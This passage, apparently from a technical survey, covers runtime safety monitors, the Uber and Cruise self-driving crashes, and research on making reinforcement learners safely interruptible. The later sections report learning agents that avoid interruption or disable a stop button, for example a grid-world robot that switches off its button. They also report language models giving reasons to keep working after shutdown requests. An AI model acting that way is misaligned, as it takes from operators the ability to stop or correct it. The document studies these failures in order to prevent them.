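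The agenda also describes monitors that calculate which states the machine could reach next while it is running. The cart's half-second calculation is a small version of this. A real machine may have many more variables, and the monitor has to finish before its answer is out of date.

The learned controller's freedom depends on the size of the recoverable region. If engineers can prove only a small region safe, the monitor will keep interrupting harmless behaviour. For instance, the cart's true recoverable region has a curved boundary, and any ellipse that fits inside it leaves out some recoverable states.

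Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several safe controllers. Their system constructs a safe region for the current context while the robot is running, and it can switch between the safe controllers during a recovery. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The system also protected the robot from the errors of a controller trained by behavioural cloning (copying recorded demonstrations). Fault injection tests only the faults that the experimenters thought of, so safety under other faults still depends on the calculated region being correct.

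Jäger and colleagues contrast Simplex with safety filters, which adjust an unsafe command instead of switching controllers. Filters must solve an optimisation problem during operation and can introduce chattering. A closely related design, the shield, permits a learning system only the actions that a separate model or rule classifies as safe.

Recovery may also have a time limit. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers neither set a real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course nor try to make the safe operating region as large as possible. These two aims can conflict, because a larger region may include states from which recovery takes longer.

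### When the monitor is wrong too

The monitor's guarantee holds only if its model of the machine is accurate. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², the monitor still switches with 6 metres left, but the cart needs 8 metres to stop. It hits the wall at 2 m/s, even though the safe controller and the monitor both worked as designed.

Wang and colleagues add a component that estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from the model. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a safe controller built to tolerate such departures. In 5,000 aircraft simulations with different starting states and failure times, the component detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. Its estimate remains accurate even when the high-performance controller issues bad commands. But the design assumes that the sensors and actuators never fail.

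Running the two controllers on the same computer creates another shared weakness. A faulty high-performance controller might corrupt the monitor's memory, or use so much processor time that the safe controller acts too late. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the high-performance controller can't corrupt the safe controller, and that the safe controller always runs on time.

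Sharing sensors is harder to avoid, because both controllers need the machine's position. Suppose the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 4 metres. There appears to be plenty of room, so the fast controller keeps going and the monitor allows it. When the monitor finally switches controllers, the wall is only 2 metres away, and the cart hits it at about 2.8 m/s.

A separate sensor for the monitor would help if it failed independently of the controller's sensor. If each gave a dangerous reading on one trip in a thousand, both would do so together on one trip in a million. But two sensors of the same type often fail for the same reason. Brooks's simulator included sonar beams that glanced off walls and didn't return in time, and a second sonar pointing at the same wall from nearly the same angle could easily miss it too.

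## Two self-driving car accidents in which the stop logic failed

A factory robot's arm stands still when a safety circuit blocks its motors, but a moving car keeps going when software blocks its brakes. Uber built such a block into its self-driving test cars, and in March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped, but its software misjudged the collision and it started moving again with her underneath.

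### Tempe, March 2018

The test car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was driving itself at about 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a timeline from the car's records.

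| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
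| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppression ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

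The car lost a few miles per hour towards the end only because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. Without them it couldn't detect her movement, so it treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along her lane and pass beside the car. The software could sometimes use the speed of people it classified as pedestrians to predict that they would cross, but it never classified her as one.

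At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally determined that she was in the car's path. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

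Perception kept running during that second. The software still had the wrong label for her, but it correctly predicted that she was in the way, and that prediction did not change. It had the belief it needed to brake, but action suppression prevented it from braking.

The operator received no signal that this had begun. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. The alert came 0.8 seconds after she looked up.

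### What the one-second delay cost

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. After the one-second delay, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually. Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact, and it needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². The rule would therefore have prevented hard braking even then, and the operator would only have heard the alert a second sooner.

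The rule against braking to soften a collision was therefore a second block, and unlike the delay it never expired. The car hit her at 39 mph. If Uber had removed both blocks, the car would have hit her at roughly 30 mph with the increase in deceleration limited to 5 m/s³, or roughly 22 mph with the 20 m/s³ limit Uber adopted afterwards. These rough estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and the factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and slowing the car would have given her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car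 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber's design switched that system off whenever its own software was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars the previous autumn, after a tablet made it easier for one person to record events. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

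### Why anyone would delay an emergency stop

Uber told investigators that it had added action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that wasn't there and would have made the car swerve or brake violently. Needless braking is also dangerous, because the vehicle behind may hit the car. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The counts don't show how many of these followed needless braking.

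Cruise's cars later had this opposite fault. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated reports that they braked unexpectedly when other road users were close behind. In its recall report, Cruise (2024) identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, though it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. According to NHTSA, the remedy included better perception, prediction and planning. Cruise reduced the false alarms mainly by making the software's beliefs more accurate, whereas Uber had held back the car's response.

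A simple calculation shows why false alarms are so hard to avoid. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, that braking would prevent the collision, and that p is the probability that the hazard is real. Braking is the better choice if

100p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above about 1%. A car that follows this rule will brake for many hazards that turn out not to exist, and the more often it does so, the more its engineers will want to make it wait for better evidence. Fighter-jet engineers faced similar pressure over nuisance warnings.

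But the car keeps moving while the software waits. At 43 mph, it travels about 19 metres during the one-second check, and in Tempe less than 4 metres remained when the check ended. Blocking an action is safe only when leaving it out is safe. A stopped lathe is harmless, but a car that is kept from braking may hit someone. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to intervene, but gave her no signal that the software was waiting for her.

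The software also had an option between braking hard and doing nothing. It could have started the alert and the gradual slowdown at 1.2 seconds while it went on checking. A false alarm would then have caused only a beep and a slight slowdown. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake for a collision that was already unavoidable.

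Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a redesigned system. Uber had shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it, and the software now braked even if it could only make a collision less severe. The software also kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on, and put a second employee back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman.

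Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments, which was then voluntary, and that Arizona approve a company's plan for managing risk before allowing it to test.

### San Francisco, October 2023

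Shortly before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the lane of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise (2024) published an investigation of what followed, including a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The consultants relied on Cruise's data and interviews with its engineers, and Cruise redacted much of the technical detail.

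The woman landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The taxi began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The stop logic failed after the collision.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose a response, based partly on which part of the car had been hit. Just before contact, the woman was lying so low that the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. Because of this poor tracking data, the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although she had been in front of the bumper.

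A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane. The car braked to a stop about 1.8 seconds after contact, stood still for less than a tenth of a second, and drove off. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response did not require it to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software concluded that the car still had to pull over. If either belief had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

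The car had the evidence to correct the first belief. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The car stopped because of a reading from its wheels. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. About 5.8 seconds after contact, the software registered this mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later. Like the delivery robot that attributed a blocked crossing to a wheel fault, the car had mistaken an obstruction for a fault of its own, but this time the mistake happened to produce the right action.

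### When a car should stay where it is

Self-driving car engineers use the term minimal-risk condition for the state a car should reach when it can't safely continue its trip, and minimal-risk manoeuvre for how it gets there. Unlike a lathe, a car can stop in several ways, and each is dangerous in some situations. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind, and one that pulls over has to drive through surroundings it may have misjudged.

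Cruise ranked its cars' malfunctions from 1 to 5 and limited a car's movement more when its systems were less reliable. At level 3, the car could still pull over. At level 4, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and at level 5, it stopped quickly in its lane.

That principle would have kept the taxi still, but the scale measured equipment failures. Exponent found no failure of a sensor, actuator or computer that could have contributed to the accident. The software made a bad estimate while its equipment was working, and until the wheel readings diverged, nothing on the scale indicated that the software was less reliable.

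The brief halt also lacked the kind of check that a manual reset requires in a robot cell. Exponent pointed out that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who monitored accidents. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one of them saw the woman flung onto the car and could hear the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. The halt was far too short for either of them to intervene.

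A stop that leaves a wrong belief in place protects people only while it lasts, because the system will act on that belief once it can move again. Keeping the taxi still until someone had looked underneath would have prevented the dragging, whatever the software believed about the impact.

Keeping every car still after every collision would create other dangers. After a scraped door on a fast road, moving out of traffic is probably better. Waiting also wouldn't have undone the first impact, and somebody would still have had to free the woman. A more workable rule would make the car stay put whenever it can't account for the person or object it has just hit, and let it pull over otherwise. That rule depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, which it failed to do here.

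### The recall and the permit

On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled its collision detection software, in a recall that covered 950 units. Cruise said in its filing that this software decided whether a car pulled over or remained stationary. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said the fault was that a car would try to pull over when it should have remained stationary. NHTSA warned that moving after a crash could injure someone further or cause another crash. Cruise updated the software over the air in its supervised test fleet. NHTSA then closed an investigation, opened on 16 October, into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians.

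California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, as Cruise acknowledged, its staff had not disclosed the second movement when they met the department the morning after the accident. The law firm that investigated for Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials that day. In meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise's staff planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, so they did not point it out. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. Employees said they discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments the same day. Koopman (2024), a safety analysis based on the same investigation, records that many of Cruise's leaders lost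 their jobs and that the company then cut 24% of its workforce.

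## Reinforcement learners that do not learn from being interrupted

Unlike a robot arm with a fixed program, a reinforcement learner keeps adjusting its policy to earn more reward. If being interrupted reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to disable the stop button.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for a way to interrupt a reinforcement learner repeatedly without teaching it to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They assumed the designers had already chosen the right reward for the task, so they addressed only the bias that the interruptions add.

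### A warehouse robot in the rain

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, and the robot earns nothing.

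If each trip and each spell of sorting counts as one job, a trip now earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. Sorting still earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside.

The robot calculates correctly, but it has learned a different task from the one its designers set, because it treats the person who comes out in the rain as part of the task. That person wanted to protect the robot and had no objection to the trips. The delivery robot that attributed a blocked crossing to its wheels made a similar mistake, treating a person's intervention as a fact about the world.

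### Overriding the policy

Orseau and Armstrong propose overriding the robot's policy while leaving its observations alone. For example, the operator could press a button that makes the robot drive indoors, and the robot's history would record "drive inside" as its own action.

Their interruption scheme has three parts. The trigger, I, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far. It might be 1 when the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or when an authorised remote control sends a signal. The bound, θ (theta), limits the probability that the trigger takes effect. The safe policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, chooses the actions during the interruption, for instance by stepping back from the cliff. If the agent's own policy is π, its probability of taking action a after history h is

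θI(h) × πᴵᴺᵀ(a|h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a|h)

Suppose the robot is outside, where under its own policy it would carry a box with probability 0.9 and drive inside with probability 0.1. Under the safe policy it always drives inside. The operator presses the button, so I is 1, and θ is 0.8. The robot then drives inside with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 and carries the box with probability 0.18.

θ has nothing to do with how often the operator presses the button. It is the probability that the robot obeys once the operator has pressed it. A stop button that works 80% of the time looks like a poor safety device, but the learning proofs need θ to start below 1.

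### The term that lets interruptions in

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms, keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. After each step, the agent receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target, where α is the learning rate.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

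Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all the actions available in s′, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next. If an interruption forces a poor action, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for the action that led to s′.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the effect with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, the agent can take action b, which earns 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 again and action b earns 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take action b with probability θ.

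If nobody interrupts, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If θ is at least 0.5, the same policy is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The first term is the reward for leaving state 1. The second is a half chance of earning 1 in state 2, discounted by one step. The third is generous because it leaves out any further interruptions. Always taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it will really receive therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it.

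Sarsa drifts towards this policy. Suppose its table starts with the correct values for an agent that nobody interrupts. In state 2, a is worth 2 and b is worth 1, because b earns nothing now and half of 2 from the next step on. When the agent takes a in state 1, Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 if the agent takes a next, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if an interruption forces b. With interruptions on half the visits, the average target is 1.75, which is less than 1.8. Q-learning's target is 2 whether or not the agent is interrupted.

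Q-learning still learns from the interrupted steps. When an interruption forces b in state 2, the agent correctly records that b earns 0 there and leaves its estimate for a unchanged. This works only if the agent records the action it carried out. If it recorded a when it had carried out b, it would learn that a earns nothing, and the bias would return. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies what various algorithms learn when something changes their actions.

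Sarsa needs only a small change, and Orseau and Armstrong call the modified version Safe Sarsa. Its update draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. In the example, an agent forced to take b in state 2 updates its estimate for state 1 as if it had followed its own policy in state 2, where it would usually take a. Safe Sarsa converges to the values that ordinary Sarsa would reach without interruptions.

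### Why the agent must sometimes ignore the button

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which interruptions can prevent.

Suppose θ were always 1 in state 2. The agent would never take a there, so if its estimate for a started at 0, it would stay at 0. Taking a in state 1 would then seem to be worth at most 1.45, and even a Q-learning agent would choose b, which is worth 1.8. The agent must sometimes act without being interrupted to learn what its own choice earns.

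θ therefore rises to 1 only in the limit. Meanwhile ε, the probability that the agent explores by picking a random action, falls to 0, so that the agent ends up acting on what it has learned. One pair of schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is, on the nth visit to a state,

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and no greater than 1. If there are m actions, the chance that the agent tries a particular one on that visit is at least ε(1 − θ)/m, which equals cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, which is enough to guarantee infinitely many tries. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the agent might stop trying some actions for good.

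If c′ is 1, the agent ignores 10% of button presses on its hundredth visit to a state and 1% on its ten-thousandth. Another sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c′/log t, which uses the time t instead of the number of visits. With c′ still at 1 and a natural logarithm, the agent ignores about 7% of presses even after a million steps, which is hard to accept if the button protects people.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these schedules have to work even if the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could use faster ones. Orseau and Armstrong left open how much faster θ can rise. Designers can also avoid the problem by finishing training first, because an agent that has found the best policy and stopped learning can obey every interruption. The difficulty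 is with agents that keep learning while people use them.

### A universal agent

Warehouses don't have a finite set of states that a robot can revisit forever, so Orseau and Armstrong also considered an agent that doesn't need this assumption, though no real computer could run it. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had designed the agent to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. It goes through a list of all such environments, adopts the first one that fits its history, and follows the best policy for that environment, occasionally exploring at random.

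The original agent starts exploring with probability 1/t at time t. Interruptions would often cut this rare exploration short, so θ would have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore 38% of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, with a probability that shrinks roughly as 1/√t, which allows the faster schedule 1 − 1/log t. They also kept its policy fixed between explorations to simplify the proof.

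The proof works by showing that the agent eventually discards any false model that makes it behave noticeably worse than it could. For any such model, some short sequence of actions will produce an observation that contradicts it. The agent's explorations grow longer, and infinitely many of them run uninterrupted for long enough that one eventually contains that sequence by chance. Interruptions can delay this test, but they can't make the agent reject the true model, because they change only the agent's actions, not how the environment responds to them.

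The guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning because the agent's shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero only on average over time, which allows for occasional lapses during exploration. Even so, Orseau and Armstrong present the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. The result does refute the claim that every such agent must resist, but it depends on an unusual design in which the agent plans as though it will choose all its own later actions.

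### What the agent assumes about the future

In the limit, a safely interruptible agent has the same estimates about its task as if it had never been interrupted, and it acts as if it will never be interrupted again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the aim in the same way and treats it as part of corrigibility, a system's willingness to let its operators correct it. In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Armstrong (2016) defines corrigibility more narrowly as safe change of an agent's values, and interruptibility as safe change of its policy.

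The safely interruptible warehouse robot values a trip outside at 1, so it keeps going out. This value is too high as a forecast, because people step in on half the trips and the robot ends up back indoors with nothing. It earns an average of 0.5 when it could have earned 0.6. But a trip would earn 1 if nobody stepped in, and the designers wanted the robot to choose on that basis.

An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted does not prepare for interruptions, even when it should. Orseau and Armstrong describe an operator who interrupts a robot every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. A robot that assumes it will never be interrupted might begin a forty-minute job at 1:50 and leave a pallet in the middle of the loading bay. The operator would want it to accept the interruption but also to finish or put down its work beforehand, which requires predicting the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong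 left this problem open and thought it might need a completely different solution.

A more capable agent might also predict interruptions when the designers don't want it to. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) objects that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. An agent that read its own program could compare 1.75 with 1.8 before anyone pressed the button. He adds that an agent able to reflect on the interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. The universal agent doesn't resolve this objection, because its models cover only the environment, and the interruption code is part of the agent. Armstrong's older idea of giving the agent compensating reward for an interruption is more relevant to agents that plan ahead.

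### Deleting interrupted episodes

Deleting whole interrupted trips from the robot's training data can bias what it learns. If the operator interrupts every rainy trip, only the dry ones remain, and the robot learns to predict that it never rains.

Suppose rain ruins most of the goods, so a box carried in the rain is worth only 0.1. Without interruptions, an average trip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the robot should stay inside and sort, which earns 0.6. After the deletions, every trip on record earned 1, so the robot will go outside every time, and half the time it will walk into the rain. A Q-learning robot whose policy the operator overrides would still record the rain, provided its sensors register the weather. It would also learn, from the occasional rainy trip when it ignored the button, that a box carried in the rain is worth 0.1.

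The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* formalizes the same problem with an agent that chooses between two actions worth γ/2 and γ/3. The second action leads by chance to a better or a worse outcome. Every time the worse outcome occurs, somebody interrupts the agent and deletes the episode, so the agent's estimate for that action doubles to 2γ/3. If γ is 0.9, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, above the other action's 0.45, and the agent now prefers the action that leads to interruptions. The bias remains even if a small, constant fraction of these episodes escape deletion.

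The standard correction for data collected under the wrong policy is to weight each episode by how much more likely it would have been under the right one. Armstrong proved in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that this can also fail. In his example, an agent's own policy chooses equally between outcomes worth −1 and −3, so the correct estimate is −2. Interruptions force the −3 outcome with a probability of 1 − 1/(n log n) in the nth episode. Episodes that end in −1 become very rare, and each has a weight of n log n, which is about 6,900 in the thousandth episode. Each one outweighs the earlier data when it occurs, so the estimate never converges to −2.

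The correction works if the probability of interruption rises more slowly, for instance as 1 − 1/log n. So even with the correction, the agent must sometimes ignore the button.

### Pruning the data of several learners

Discarding data can work if the learner discards the right data. El Mhamdi and colleagues developed a way to do this for groups of learners, in which one learner can learn from another's interruptions.

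In one thought experiment, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the penalty for this is smaller than the reward it would lose if Adam braked. If it then snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't brake safely. Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not help, because Adam's interruptions are part of the environment that Bob's car learns about.

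If every learner can observe what all the others do, Q-learning is still enough. Bob's car keeps separate estimates for when Adam's car brakes and when it doesn't, and interruptions change only how often each case occurs. But the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of cars. Five cars with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations of actions in every state, so designers often have each car keep estimates only for its own ten actions.

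Those independent learners fail even in a simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 and explores 20% of the time, picking 0 in half of those cases. Without interruptions, the first agent earns a reward 10% of the time when it plays 0. With θ at 0.9, that falls to 1%. The first agent can't tell that its partner is being interrupted, so it learns that playing 0 rarely earns a reward.

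El Mhamdi and colleagues give every agent a signal at the end of each step showing whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, all the agents discard the step. Unlike deleting rainy trips, this doesn't favour good outcomes over bad ones, because in their model the decision to interrupt depends on the state before the action and not on how the action turns out.

In the warehouse example, the robot would keep the step in which it went outside and found rain, and discard only the next step, in which the operator was driving it. Deleting the whole trip would also delete the record of the rain. The bias would return if an operator waited to see how each step turned out before marking it as interrupted.

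The agents receive an explicit report of each interruption and use it only to decide what to ignore. The proof shows that interruptions don't bias what an agent learns from a given state and action. This is weaker than the result for a single agent, because groups of learners often have no guarantee of settling on a best policy. If the group could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions may still push it towards one of them.

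### Moving the learner into a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, alter the evidence much more. When somebody presses the stop button, the robot's software starts receiving images and other sensor readings from a simulated copy of its surroundings. Its commands go to a simulated robot, which continues the task and collects reward. The real robot stops, and the operator can steer it by remote control.

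They reject the simpler idea of hiding the button from the robot's sensors, because the robot could still learn by trial and error that locking a certain door leads to longer trials and more reward.

The software returns from the simulation to the real robot in two phases, because the operator may have left the robot far from its work. When the operator releases the button, a copy of the software with learning switched off takes control of the real robot and steers it back to the task, while the original keeps learning in the simulation. Once the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward it has ever received, the original replaces the copy.

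Riedl and Harrison tested this in a grid world, a small map of square cells. The robot received a reward of 10 for each step in a blue cell and -1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked a circuit and regularly pressed the button, which sent the robot in a random direction. The robot could go to the button and disable it. Each training run had 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

| Condition | Total reward in a trial | Did the robot disable the button? |
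|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the simulation and two-phase return | 9,967 | No |
| The same, with an immediate return | 9,758 | No |

In the third row, the robot went out of its way to disable the button, which is the behaviour that worried Orseau and Armstrong. It lost only 22 points by doing so. The immediate return in the last row stopped working when Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the blue cell, and the robot disabled the button every time. With the two-phase return, it still left the button alone.

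The 9,967 in the fourth row includes reward for work the robot did not do. The real robot spent 263 steps away from the blue cell while its software recorded it as being there. In a warehouse, the robot would have a record of carrying boxes that were still outside, and anything that relied on its count would be wrong. The experiment could not show this problem because the grid-world robot kept only a table of values and no record of finished work.

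The simulation has one clear advantage over the interruption scheme, which is that the real robot can obey every press. The software keeps exploring in the simulation, so it doesn't need to escape interruptions to learn. But the simulation has to be accurate. If the task is harder there than in the real world, the robot may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the robot may learn to press it. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to work on an agent that can inspect and change its own code.

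### Neural networks and language models

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store each estimate as a separate entry in a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network might overfit to the states where interruptions often take the agent. They suggest training more often on steps from long stretches without interruptions, but leave this to future work.

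In early experiments, Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and ended the attempt whenever the cart went more than one unit to the right. With these interruptions, the cart's average position was further left under both algorithms, at −0.16 instead of −0.07 for Q-learning. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, because the results took a long time to stabilise and the method might have had flaws. Even a real shift in Q-learning wouldn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a temporary change of policy. Ending the attempt also takes away future reward, as carrying the warehouse robot indoors does.

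Many current systems learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes policy gradient, like Sarsa, as unsafe by default but sometimes repairable. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learns from a person's preferences between short clips of its behaviour. It argues that this agent is safely interruptible because a person would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids an interruption, but this holds only if the person recognises that the agent is avoiding one.

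*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies a partial version of the idea to drones. The network receives a signal that an override is in progress, and overrides become more frequent during training. For steps under override, the policy update omits the term that makes well-rewarded actions more likely but keeps an entropy term, which discourages the policy from becoming too predictable. A second network, the critic, which estimates future reward, still learns from the actions the drone carried out during overrides. If overrides reduce the reward, the critic will probably give lower values to the situations that lead to them, and the policy could learn to avoid those situations. Interruptions affect what Sarsa learns in the same way. The design is meant to help a drone cope with takeovers and handbacks, so its developers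 may want overrides to have some influence on the policy.

Recent work on language models has mostly examined whether they comply when told to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent tasks and examines the reasons models give for continuing, such as finishing the task or doubting the request's authority. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) alters a small model's internal activity so that it chooses "stop" more often. Neither paper removes the effect of interruptions on training.

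The meaning of "interruptibility" has also broadened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. An agent could meet that definition and still learn to avoid interruptions. For example, the warehouse robot that stays indoors hasn't tampered with its stop button, but it has learned to avoid the only place where anyone would press it.

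## What a learner is told when its action is replaced

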